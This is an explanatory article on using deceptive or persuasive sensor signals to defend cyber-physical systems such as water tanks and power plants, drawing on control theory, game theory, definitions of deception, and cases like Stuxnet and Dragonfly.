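# Deceptive signals as a defence for cyber-physical systems

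## Why an attacker on a physical system needs to know its state

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a power grid, a factory or a vehicle, that computers control through networked sensors and actuators. An attacker who gets into the network can steal data, and can also send commands that open a breaker or shut a valve. The state of the system is the set of quantities, such as temperatures, positions or voltages, that describe it at a given moment and determine how it evolves. An attacker who wants to damage the process or steer it to a particular state usually has to know its current state.

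One line of research studies defences that exploit the attacker's need to know the system's state. The defender controls part of what the attacker can observe, and can shape those signals so that the attacker's best decision does less harm. A signal shaped to steer another party's perception of the state is called a deceptive signal. Much of the work on such signals combines game theory with control theory, the mathematics of keeping a process where its operator wants it.

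### The control loop

NIST, the American standards agency, gives the standard account of the control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, a switch or a motor. The actuator changes the process, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the plant.

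Take a town's water tank. A sensor reports the water level once a minute, a controller compares it with the normal level, and a motorised valve lets in more water or less. Let x(k) stand for the level in minute k, in centimetres above normal, so that the operator wants x to be zero. Let u(k) be the command to the valve, in centimetres of water added or held back. Households draw water unpredictably, and w(k) stands for the resulting random disturbance. Then

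x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k).

The next minute's level is what carries over from this minute's level, plus the effect of the valve, plus random variation. In the tank, A and B both equal 1 because the water already there stays and a command for 5 centimetres adds 5 centimetres. In a larger system, x is a list of numbers, and A and B are matrices (tables of numbers) that record how strongly each quantity and each command affects every quantity one step later. Few real processes are exactly linear, but most behave almost linearly near their normal operating point, where operators try to keep them.

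*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review by Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), uses the same model throughout. In its example of seven connected tanks, the operator measures the level in the first tank but judges performance by the level in the sixth. A second equation, y(k) = C x(k) + v(k), therefore describes the measurements, where C selects the quantities the sensors measure and v(k) is measurement error.

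An adversary can add false data to this loop's sensor or actuator channels, which is the case Anand and colleagues mostly treat. It can also take over the controller without anyone noticing, as in the model in *Secure Sensor Design Against Undetected Infiltration* (Sayin and Başar, 2018). In the tank, that adversary reads the level every minute and sets the valve.

An attacker who controls a valve cannot set it freely, because operators commonly run a detector that compares each reading with a model's prediction and raises an alarm when the gap passes a threshold. Anand and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it keeps the gap under that threshold. An attacker with long-term plans has to do this, which requires precision.

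### What the adversary does with the state

Suppose an adversary wants to hold the level in a tank at 20 centimetres above normal, high enough to strain an old seam in the wall but safely below a float alarm at 35. If the level is at 12, the right command is to raise it by 8, and if it is at 27, the right command is to lower it by 7, so the adversary needs to know the level to choose the command. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) expresses this dependence by defining the attack at step k as a function of the adversary's prior knowledge of the system and the sensor and actuator data available to it by then.

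The adversary also needs the state to check whether a command worked. Having ordered 5 centimetres of water, the adversary checks whether the level rose by about 5. If it rose by only 1, the valve may be stuck, a safety device may have overridden the command, or the adversary's estimate of B may be wrong. One reading is not enough to tell, because households may have drawn a lot of water that minute. But if disturbances are typically about 2 centimetres, the average of ten such trials has a typical error of about 0.6 centimetres, which makes it easy to spot a valve that delivers a fifth of what it should. Sayin and Başar (2019) write in *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* that adversaries look for the state both to learn how the system behaves and to find out whether their actions succeeded.

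Some intruders lack this knowledge. The December 2025 joint advisory *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, from the FBI, CISA and NSA, describes groups that find poorly protected control panels on the internet and change whatever settings the screen offers. These groups often misunderstand the process they are trying to disrupt and cannot reliably estimate the effects of their actions. Victims most often reported a temporary loss of view, which forced staff to run the process by hand.

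Some of these attacks did cause physical damage, however. Withholding the system's state does little against an attacker who will settle for any harm, but it matters more as the attacker's goal becomes more specific.

### Why a plan made blind drifts

Without randomness, an adversary who knew A, B and the starting level could compute all future levels in advance and wouldn't need live readings. Control theorists have constructed stealthy attacks of this kind for systems without randomness, as Sayin and Başar note in the 2018 paper. Randomness makes the advance calculation unreliable, so the adversary needs live readings.

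Suppose the disturbance to the tank's level each minute has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 2 centimetres. Its variance is the square of that, 4, and the variances of independent disturbances add up. The adversary knows that the level starts at exactly zero, orders a rise of 20 centimetres in the first minute, and cannot observe the level after that. After 4 minutes the variance around the target is 4 × 4 = 16, so the level typically misses the target by 4 centimetres. The typical miss grows to 10 centimetres after 25 minutes and 20 centimetres after 100. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the chance that the level is above the alarm at 35 centimetres is about one in fifteen after 25 minutes and more than one in five after 100.

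An attacker with exact readings can correct the level every minute, so it misses its target by only the latest disturbance, 2 centimetres, whether the attack has lasted one minute or 100.

The size of the drift depends on A. A tank that drains faster when it is fuller partly corrects itself, so A is below 1 and old disturbances fade. In an unstable process, such as a chemical reactor that heats up faster the hotter it is, A is above 1 and old disturbances grow. With the same disturbances as before, the typical miss, in centimetres or the process's own unit, is as follows.

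| Process | Blind, after 4 steps | Blind, after 25 steps | Exact reading at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correcting (A = 0.9) | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Plain tank (A = 1) | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Unstable (A = 1.1) | 4.7 | 47 | 2 |

Sensor readings are much more valuable to an attacker when the process does not settle by itself, though they have modest value even when it does. Sayin and Başar base their 2018 defence on the argument that an adversary must rely on the sensors, because noise in the state makes a plan fixed beforehand ineffective for steering the system. They add that even an adversary who feeds false readings to the alarm still needs the true ones.

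### Two long intrusions

The readings are most useful to an adversary who stays for a long time, and some have stayed for years. Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It probably first infected systems there in late 2007 and went undetected until 2010, according to the congressional testimony of Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on the case. In *Fully Operational*, Zetter (2025) stresses how much its makers had to know about the Siemens control software, the materials of the centrifuges and the behaviour of the uranium gas. They tested the attack on a makeshift set of centrifuges of the same design.

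Stuxnet's first version closed exit valves for two hours, or until the pressure inside reached five times its normal value. The second condition is a simple form of state feedback, since the attack used a pressure reading to determine when to stop. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges on a timed schedule. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reconstruct one sequence in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, in which the malware commanded up to 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes and, about 27 days later, a slowdown towards 2 hertz for fifty minutes. They point out that the motors may never have reached either speed in that time, so the effect of a timed attack was hard to foresee.

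It is also hard to tell afterwards whether an attack worked. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would explain. But up to a tenth of these machines could fail in an ordinary year, and bad manufacturing was another possible cause. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but leave the question open.

Dragonfly is security researchers' name for a group of intruders in the energy sector. A US indictment from August 2021 identifies three of them as officers of Russia's Federal Security Service. It alleges that they worked from 2012 to 2017 to keep covert access to the networks of oil and gas firms, nuclear plants and utilities, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. In the first phase, they hid malware in software updates from control-system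 suppliers and infected more than 17,000 devices.

The intruders spent much of their access gathering information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reports in *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* that they collected and stole data on control systems. A government warning of March 2018, covered in Power Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actors Have Gained Access to Power Plant ICS Systems*, concerned machines on corporate networks that held data output from power plant control systems. The Department of Justice says that such access would have let Russia disrupt the systems whenever it chose.

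The same announcement describes a separate attack from 2017 that went wrong. Intruders at a foreign refinery allegedly installed malware, known as Triton, designed to stop the safety systems from working while the plant appeared to run normally. Instead, it caused a fault, and the safety systems shut the refinery down twice. The intruders had access to the system but had not foreseen how it would react.

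### Estimating the state and counting the cost

An adversary rarely sees the state itself. It sees signals and has to work back from them, and Bayes' rule is the correct way to do so. For a state x and a signal s,

p(x | s) = p(s | x) p(x) / p(s).

After seeing the signal, the adversary assigns each state a probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of that signal if the state were the true one. The mean of this posterior distribution is the posterior estimate, the adversary's best estimate of the state.

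After 25 minutes without a sensor reading, the adversary estimates the level at 20, with a variance of 100. It then gets a reading of 30 from a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 5, and so a variance of 25. If both errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule moves the estimate towards the reading by the fraction 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. The new estimate is 28, with a variance of 20.

The defender controls the factor p(s | x) through the signalling rule. This rule is the possibly random procedure that turns what the defender knows about the state into what the adversary can observe. If a sensor reported the same number at every level, p(s | x) would be the same for all x, and the adversary's beliefs about the state would not change.

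Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, and a covariance matrix collects the variances and covariances of all the quantities in one table. Suppose the levels in two connected tanks each have a variance of 100 and their covariance is 80, so they tend to rise and fall together. An adversary who learns that the first level is 10 centimetres higher than expected should estimate that the second is 8 centimetres higher than expected. The adversary's variance for the second level falls from 100 to 36 without any reading from that tank, so hiding one sensor is often not enough.

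The models also need a measure of how well each party is doing, and most of them use a quadratic cost, which charges for the square of each deviation. A level 10 centimetres off costs 100 and a level 20 off costs 400. The operator's cost in Sayin and Başar's 2018 model adds up the squared deviations of the state and the squared size of the commands. Their adversary has a cost of the same form with a different target, z, plus charges for letting the state grow large and for sending commands unlike those of an honest controller. Those last two charges stand for its wish to escape detection. For a single tank, and with the weights on the first two terms left out, the adversary pays at each step

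(x(k+1) − z)² + λ x(k+1)² + r (u(k) − u_F(k))²,

where u_F(k) is the honest command and λ and r say how cautious the adversary is.

With a squared cost, if the adversary cares only about the first term, its best command moves the posterior estimate to the target. Its expected cost is then the posterior variance of the state plus a fixed amount for the next disturbance. In the example, the posterior variance is 100 with no reading, 20 with the imperfect reading and 0 with an exact one, and the disturbance adds 4 in each case. A signal's value to the adversary is therefore the amount by which it lowers the expected cost, and the defender can try to reduce that amount.

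How well each party does depends on what the other does, so the situation is a game, and the two players know different things. Game theorists represent a player's private information as its type. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, give the example of a user who asks for higher privileges on a computer system. Granting the request helps if the user is legitimate and harms if the user is an intruder. The user knows their own type, but the defender has only a probability for each type and has to choose the response that is best on average.

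### What the defender has on its side

Huang and Zhu compare the defender of a computer network to a blind person competing with a sighted one in a well-lit room, and defensive deception to turning off the light. The defender of a physical process starts in a better position to know its state. It knows the plant, including A, B and the usual size of the disturbances, and it chooses which sensors to install and what they send. An adversary inside the controller sees only the data the controller receives.

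This advantage does not depend on secrecy. Engineers design the sensors first and then build the controller around them, knowing how the readings relate to the state, so an intruder in the controller may well know it too. Sayin and Başar assume in the 2018 paper that the adversary knows the rule. The defender still moves first, because it fixes the sensor outputs before anyone breaks in. Because the design is done in advance, the plant also needs no extra computation while it runs.

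An adversary who gets into a sensor with access to the true state can bypass the defence. Sayin and Başar therefore make each output depend only on the current state, so that the sensor need not store past states where an intruder could find them. Until someone detects the intrusion, the defender also cannot be sure who is reading the signals. The honest controller depends on the same signals, so a distortion that hampers an adversary can also reduce the operator's control of the tank.

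## What makes a signal deceptive

A defender can shape sensor outputs without sending a false reading, and the adversary may know exactly how the defender does it. Whether such signals count as deceptive depends on the definition, and Sayin and Başar use a broad one. They call an informed party, or the signal it crafts, deceptive if the party strategically shapes its private information to control how an uninformed party perceives that information. The informed party can do this by removing, changing or adding content.

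This definition concerns purpose and method. A deceptive signal need not be false, and the attempt to deceive need not succeed. For example, leaving a pipe in a plant without a sensor is deceptive if the engineers did it to steer an intruder, but not if they ran out of money.

Their second definition covers deception-as-defence, in which the defender designs the information to persuade a malicious party, without forcing it, to pursue only the part of its aims that also suits the defender. This assumes that the two sides' aims overlap.

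Suppose an adversary has taken over the valve of the town's water tank. Let a be the correction that would bring the level back to normal, and let b be the extra water, positive or negative, that would put the most strain on a weak pipe at that moment. They are independent, with mean zero and variances of 100 and 25 respectively. The operator wants the command a. The adversary wants a + b rather than b alone, because a level far from normal would set off an alarm. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the command it wants and the command the valve receives.

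| What the signal reveals | Adversary's best command | Defender's average cost | Adversary's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both a and b | a + b | 25 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 125 |
| Only a | a | 0 | 25 |

Hiding everything hurts the adversary most, but it makes the defender's loss four times as large as hiding nothing does. If the signal reveals only a, the adversary runs the tank just as the operator would, because a is the adversary's best estimate of a + b.

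The middle row shows why Sayin and Başar distinguish their approach from defences that make an adversary suspicious of all its information. Sabotaging the adversary is the best choice only when the two sides' objectives are completely opposed, and deception-as-defence is then equivalent to sabotage. Sayin and Başar also distinguish their approach from lying, which they define as passing off quite different information as the real information. A lie works while the adversary trusts it, but once the adversary suspects lies, it doubts every signal, as in the middle row.

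### Definitions that require a false belief

Philosophers usually set a stricter test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Lying is traditionally defined as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it.

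A true statement can deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement meant to mislead.

The deceiver also does not have to address the victim. If two criminals suspect that the FBI is tapping their phone and one of them names a false time for a pick-up, he deceives the agents without lying to them, since he is speaking to his partner. An adversary hidden in a plant's controller is in the same position as the agents, because the sensor sends its readings to the controller. By the traditional definition of lying, even a made-up reading would not be a lie to the adversary.

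Some philosophers also count it as deception to prevent someone from gaining a true belief. The encyclopedia reports the objection that this only keeps the person ignorant, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. With the signal that reveals only a, the adversary never learns b but has no false belief about it, so these philosophers would disagree about whether the signal is deceptive.

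Definitions from computer security can be narrower still. Zhu (2019), in *Game Theory for Cyber Deception*, describes cyber deception as causing people or computer systems to have false beliefs and to behave against their interests. The signal that reveals only *a* creates no false beliefs, and it doesn't lead the adversary to act against its interests, since ignoring the signal would raise the adversary's cost from 25 to 125.

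Biologists and philosophers use signalling theory to study communication in animals as well as people, so its definition of deception can't depend on intentions, which a firefly lacks. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that uses only probabilities and payoffs. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

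Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, show that Skyrms's definition is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find it empty. Your probabilities for the three cups change from one third each to one half, one half and zero. Because one false possibility has become more likely, the empty cup counts as misinformation under Skyrms's test, even though you have learned something. They propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender also benefits in a way that explains why such signals persist. Fallis and Lewis drop the condition that the receiver must be worse off, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good.

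### Can a signal deceive an adversary who knows the rule?

Sayin and Başar assume that the adversary knows the signalling rule, because adversaries can eventually learn any widely used defence. This seems to leave no room for deception, and a small example illustrates the difficulty.

Suppose the tank is nearly full on 60 days out of 100 and at a normal level on the other 40. Each day the adversary decides whether to open the valve. If the tank is nearly full, opening the valve makes it overflow and the adversary gains 1. Otherwise, opening it only trips an alarm and the adversary loses 1. The adversary therefore attacks when it thinks the tank is more likely to be nearly full than not. The defender reports "normal" on all 40 normal days and on 30 of the 60 nearly full days, picked at random, and reports "full" on the other 30.

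The argument that this deceives nobody has four steps.

1. The adversary knows the rule.
2. It applies Bayes' rule correctly. "Normal" appears on 70 days, and the tank is nearly full on 30 of them, so after that report the adversary gives "nearly full" a probability of 43%. After "full", it gives 100%.
3. Its beliefs are therefore right on average. Weighted by how often each report appears, they come to 0.7 × 43% + 0.3 × 100% = 60%, which is the true frequency. The same holds for any signalling rule if the receiver knows the rule and updates correctly.
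4. To deceive someone is to give them a false belief, so the defender has not deceived the adversary.

The first three steps are sound. The fourth does not follow, because the adversary's beliefs are right only on average across all the days, but it acts on individual days. On the 30 days when the tank is nearly full and the report is "normal", the probability it gives to the tank being nearly full falls from 60% to 43%, so it does not cause an overflow that it otherwise would have. Similarly, a poker player who knows exactly how often his opponent bluffs may still fold the winning hand.

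The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, turns this into a definition. A message m is deceptive in state θ if some other message n would have left the receiver closer to the truth. In symbols, with μ(· | m) for the receiver's beliefs after message m,

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is below 1, ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no chance at all, and n gives it some chance. In other words, the beliefs after m are a blend of the better beliefs after n and completely mistaken ones. On a nearly full day, the report "full" would have made the adversary certain of the truth. The report "normal" leaves it with a blend of 43% truth and 57% error, so it is deceptive.

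Sobel notes that a rational receiver in such games is not deceived "on average", yet some messages still lead it to worse decisions. It knows this will happen, but can avoid it only by ignoring all messages. In the tank example, an adversary that ignored the reports would attack every day and earn 60 − 40 = 20. By following them, it attacks on 30 days and earns 30. The defender also gains, because overflows fall from 60 to 30.

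### Persuasion or deception

Those figures are the best argument for calling the defence persuasion. The adversary knows the rule, earns more with the signal than without it, and remains free to ignore it. Sayin and Başar write of persuading the adversary and argue that a transparent rule creates a relationship of trust. Sobel also accepts the word "persuasive" for a message that changes what the receiver would have done on its prior beliefs alone.

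Using "deceptive" broadly also risks making the word useless. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez finds cases of perfectly cooperative signalling, with no exploitation, that count as deceptive under definitions like Skyrms's.

The standard test case is a predatory firefly. Females of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males who respond. When the mimicry was new, a male who saw the flash became too confident that a mate was near. After enough generations, males in the model respond as if the flash meant "a mate or a predator". The flash then shows only that one or the other is there. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses whether the predator's flash still deceives once the prey have taken it into account. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that it does not, though they conceded that it seems deceptive. Their later paper, *Animal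 deception and the content of signals*, offers a new account of what a signal means, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver.

But Fallis and Lewis also give an example in which a signal misleads a receiver who responds as well as possible to the sender's strategy. There are three equally likely states. In state 1 the sender uses message M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9, in state 2 it does the reverse, and in state 3 it always sends M3. If M1 arrives in state 2, the probability the receiver assigns to the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The sender earns 10 on average, against 4.7 if it always revealed the state. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

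This example matters less than it seems, though, because the receiver responds to M1 and M2 with the same compromise action. If the sender used one message for both states, it would mislead nobody, and both sides would get the same payoffs as now. The tank example makes a stronger case for the word "deceptive", because there the misleading report changes what the adversary does.

"Persuasion" is the better word for the rule as a whole, which can leave the adversary better informed and better off. "Deception" is better kept for a single report that, on a given day, moves the adversary away from the truth as the defender planned. In this sense, "normal" is deceptive on a nearly full day, while the signal that reveals only *a* is never deceptive. Sayin and Başar's definition covers both persuasion and deception, so their term does not imply that the defence depends on a gullible adversary.

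### Neighbouring defences

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, reviewed 24 articles and sorted defensive deception into six types. Their main division, in terms borrowed from biology, is between crypsis, which hides something real, and mimesis, which shows something false. They divide crypsis by whether the defender alters the protected thing itself or hides it among other things, and by whether the defender manipulates information or relies on movement and random choice. They divide mimesis by whether it takes place once or over many rounds.

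| Type | What the defender does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Hides data by altering the data | A phone sends a map service a slightly wrong location |
| Moving target defence | Hides a system by changing or randomising it | A cloud operator places its intrusion detectors at random |
| Obfuscation | Hides real data among irrelevant data | A browser extension issues random search queries |
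| Mixing | Hides an item among other people's items as they move | Cars swap their radio pseudonyms at junctions |
| Honey-x | Shows something false, once | A network includes a fake computer, or honeypot |
| Attacker engagement | Shows something false over many rounds | A defender lets a detected intruder stay in order to study it |

Deception-as-defence does not fit neatly into one row. The defender alters its own data, which suggests perturbation. But Sayin and Başar distinguish their aim from that of the browser extension, which limits what a search company can learn about a user. They would instead lead the company to see the user in a particular, fabricated way, which is closer to mimesis.

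The techniques also differ in what they do to the adversary's beliefs about the state.

The taxonomy leaves out encryption, which gives an adversary without the key no information, so the adversary's belief doesn't change. Encryption doesn't help against an adversary inside the controller, because the controller has to decrypt the readings to use them.

Added noise leaves the adversary uncertain, but the adversary can calculate how large that uncertainty is and often reduce it. If a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the level stays constant, averaging 100 independent readings reduces the typical error to half a centimetre.

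Differential privacy also makes the adversary uncertain, but with a guarantee that holds whatever the adversary already knows. The designer picks a number ε and adds enough randomness that a small change in the data, such as altering one person's record, changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε (about 1.11 when ε = 0.1). Pawlick and colleagues classify differential privacy as perturbation. They note that the guarantee limits how much information leaks, but users cannot tell from it how far off an adversary's guesses will be.

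Obfuscation leaves the adversary unsure which of many items are real.

Moving target defence changes the system so that what an adversary has learned goes out of date. An adversary who knows about the changes becomes uncertain, while one who doesn't may be confident in false beliefs.

In *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aim to make an adversary confident in a wrong conclusion, whereas differential privacy aims to leave the adversary uncertain. Their defender steers a moving system towards a goal while the adversary watches its whole path. The defender adds small disturbances to the path so that anything the adversary infers from it will be wrong. The adversary knows what the disturbances would look like, and after each observation it runs a statistical test comparing how likely the path would be with and without them. If the adversary concludes from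 the test that there is no deception, it trusts the corrupted path. In simulations, the defender found a disturbance strength that went undetected with a probability close to 1.

The adversary in this model can be wrong about what the defender is doing, whereas in Sayin and Başar's models it knows the defender's rule and can be wrong only about the state.

### Four hard cases

Some signals that a plant could easily send are deceptive under some definitions but not others. In the table below, the adversary knows the rule in the first and last cases and assumes the report is true in the middle two.

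| Signal | Sayin and Başar | Traditional definition | Fallis and Lewis | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor reports only half the state | Deceptive if done to steer the adversary | Not deceptive | Deceptive only when it moves beliefs away from the truth | Deceptive if a full report was possible |
| A true but selective report | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive if a more accurate report was possible |
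| A fabricated reading | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive if a more accurate report was possible |
| A random reading | Deceptive if done to steer the adversary | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

A truthful report of half the state can mislead an adversary about the other half when the two are related. In the earlier example of two connected tanks, a report that the first level is 10 centimetres above normal moves the adversary's estimate of the second, also measured from normal, from 0 to 8 centimetres. The report improves the estimate on average, but in about one case in four the second level is below 4 centimetres, and the old estimate was closer.

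A sensor makes a selective report if, for example, it takes five readings of a tank's level each minute and forwards only the lowest. All the readings are genuine, but if their errors have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the lowest falls on average 5.8 centimetres below the true level. Forwarding only that reading is a form of paltering, because an adversary who takes it for an ordinary reading will overfill the tank by about that much. But an adversary who knows the rule can add back the 5.8 centimetres and get a better estimate than one ordinary reading would give, because the lowest of five varies less, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 centimetres.

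A fabricated reading can do more harm to an adversary who trusts it. If the level is 27 centimetres above normal and the sensor reports 12, an adversary aiming for 20 orders 8 more centimetres, which raises the level to 35 and sets off the float alarm. This counts as deception under all four definitions, provided the defender could have sent the true reading instead. The trick fails if the defender always subtracts 15 and the adversary knows it, because the adversary then reads 12 as 27. Against an informed adversary, the defender has to mix false reports with true ones, as in the example of the 100 days.

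An adversary who knows that a reading is random and unrelated to the level will ignore it, and in Sobel's framework a receiver who ignores the messages cannot be deceived. The reading is still deceptive under Sayin and Başar's definition, because the defender has deliberately removed all the information from it. If the adversary does not know that the number is random, the reading has the same effect as a fabricated one, and the adversary may use it to set the valve.

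## Announcing the signalling rule in advance

In Sayin and Başar's models, the defender chooses a signalling rule, the adversary knows it, and the defender then keeps to it. Game theorists call this commitment, and the defence depends on it.

Suppose a plant is exposed on 60 days out of 100, perhaps because a safety system is down for maintenance, and protected on the other 40. An attack succeeds only if the plant is exposed. As in the example of the nearly full tank, the adversary gains 1 from a successful attack and loses 1 from a failed one, so it attacks only if it thinks the plant is more likely to be exposed than protected. At exactly 50%, it does not attack. The defender knows each morning whether the plant is exposed. It loses 1 from each successful attack and nothing from failed ones.

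The tank's defender hid half of the bad days, but it could have done better. The table compares its rule with others over 100 days.

| What the defender does | Attacks | Successful attacks | Adversary's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Always reports the truth | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reports "protected" on every protected day and half of the exposed days | 30 | 30 | 30 |
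| Reports "protected" on every protected day and two thirds of the exposed days | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Promises the two-thirds rule but is free to break it | 100 | 60 | 20 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the defender reports "protected" on 80 days, and the plant is exposed on 40 of them. On those 80 days the adversary estimates exactly a 50% chance that the plant is exposed and stays away, so it attacks only on the 20 days when the defender reports "exposed". The probability of a successful attack on a given day falls from 0.6 to 0.2, although the adversary knows the rule and reasons correctly.

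### Talk without a promise

The last row of the table follows from the defender's incentives. If the adversary trusts the report and stays away whenever it hears "protected", the defender does best to report "protected" on an exposed day, whatever it promised. It does so on all 60 exposed days, which makes the probability of exposure after a "protected" report 60%, so the adversary attacks.

No other set of messages would help, because on exposed days the defender always sends whichever message is least likely to bring an attack. That message would deter the adversary only if it appeared on at least as many protected days as exposed ones, but there are 60 exposed days and only 40 protected ones. The adversary therefore ignores the reports.

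Economists call this situation cheap talk, because messages cost nothing to send and nothing binds the sender to the truth. Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed it in *Strategic Information Transmission* for a state that is a single number, such as a water level. They found that in every Nash equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports only which interval the true state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

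In a simple example, an operator has to drain a tank before a repair. The level is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 centimetres. The adversary controls the drain valve and wants to empty the tank exactly, so that the pump runs dry without the valve staying open long enough to raise an alarm. The operator wants to leave 10 centimetres in the tank. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the amount it wants drained and the amount that drains.

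Exact reports cannot stay credible, because if the adversary believed them, an operator with a level of 165 would report 155. A rough report can. Suppose the operator reports only whether the level is below or above 170, and the adversary drains the average of the reported range, 135 or 185. At a level of exactly 170, the operator would like 160 drained, which is 25 away from either amount, so it has no preference between the two reports. Below 170 it prefers that the adversary drain 135, and above 170 it prefers 185. Neither side has a reason to change its behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

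The interval for the low report is 70 centimetres wide and the other only 30, because the operator is always tempted to understate the level. Each interval has to be 40 centimetres narrower than the one below it, which is four times the disagreement, so a third would not fit. If the operator wanted to leave only 5 centimetres, three intervals would fit, about 53, 33 and 13 centimetres wide. If it wanted to leave 25 or more, no report would be informative.

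There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the reports are unrelated to the level and the adversary ignores them. In the tank, the adversary's average squared error is 833 with babbling and 308 with the two intervals. The operator's average loss is 933 with babbling and 408 with the intervals. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they have to choose before the sender learns the state.

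A defender cannot bring about an equilibrium just by preferring it. To design a sensor, the defender needs to predict what the adversary will believe. Sayin and Başar (2019) argue in *Persuasion-based Robust Sensor Design Against Attackers with Unknown Control Objectives* that this belief is not well defined when there are several Nash equilibria, because the adversary would interpret the same signal differently in each.

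The plant has only the uninformative outcome because its defender wants the adversary to stay away whatever the state. The tank's operator and the adversary both want more water drained when the level is higher. Cheap talk can convey information only through this kind of shared interest.

### A rule fixed in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) lets the sender commit to a signalling rule. Its main example is a prosecutor who chooses which tests and witnesses an investigation will use and must by law report whatever it finds. A judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that maximises convictions always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

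The two versions of the contest differ in what each party holds fixed when it considers a change. Write η for the defender's signalling rule, γ for the adversary's way of responding to signals, and J_D and J_A for their expected costs. A pair (η*, γ*) is a Nash equilibrium if

J_D(η*, γ*) ≤ J_D(η, γ*) for every η, and J_A(η*, γ*) ≤ J_A(η*, γ) for every γ.

With commitment, the defender moves first, and the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If γ*(η) is the adversary's best reply to the rule η, the defender picks η* so that

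J_D(η*, γ*(η*)) ≤ J_D(η, γ*(η)) for every η.

In the Nash condition, a defender considering reporting "protected" every day assumes the adversary will keep trusting the reports, and so expects to gain from the change. In the Stackelberg condition, the adversary responds to the announced rule, so the defender sees that the adversary would stop trusting the reports.

The defender's problem is then to choose which beliefs to induce. Under any rule, as with the nearly full tank, the adversary's beliefs average out to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the converse, that for any set of beliefs with that average there is a rule that produces it. In symbols, if belief μ arises with probability τ(μ) and the prior is μ₀,

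Σ μ τ(μ) = μ₀.

This is the only restriction. The two-thirds rule produces a belief of 50% on 80 days and 100% on 20 days, so the average belief is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

The condition also shows why no rule does better. On a graph of the defender's expected loss against the adversary's belief that the plant is exposed, the loss is zero up to a belief of 0.5, because the adversary stays away. Above 0.5 the adversary attacks, and the loss equals the belief. By mixing two beliefs, the defender can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the graph. At a prior of 0.6, the lowest loss the defender can reach is 0.2, on the line from a loss of 0 at belief 0.5 to a loss of 1 at belief 1.

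Each protected day can hide one exposed day, so 40 protected days can hide 40 exposed ones. If the plant were exposed on 90 days out of 100, the defender could hide only 10 of them, and 80 attacks would succeed. The trick works best for a plant that is protected much of the time. It works less well against an adversary that gains more from a successful attack. If the adversary gained 3 from a success and still lost 1 from a failure, it would attack whenever it put the probability of exposure above 25%. The defender would then need three protected days to hide each exposed day, and with 40 protected days about 47 attacks would succeed.

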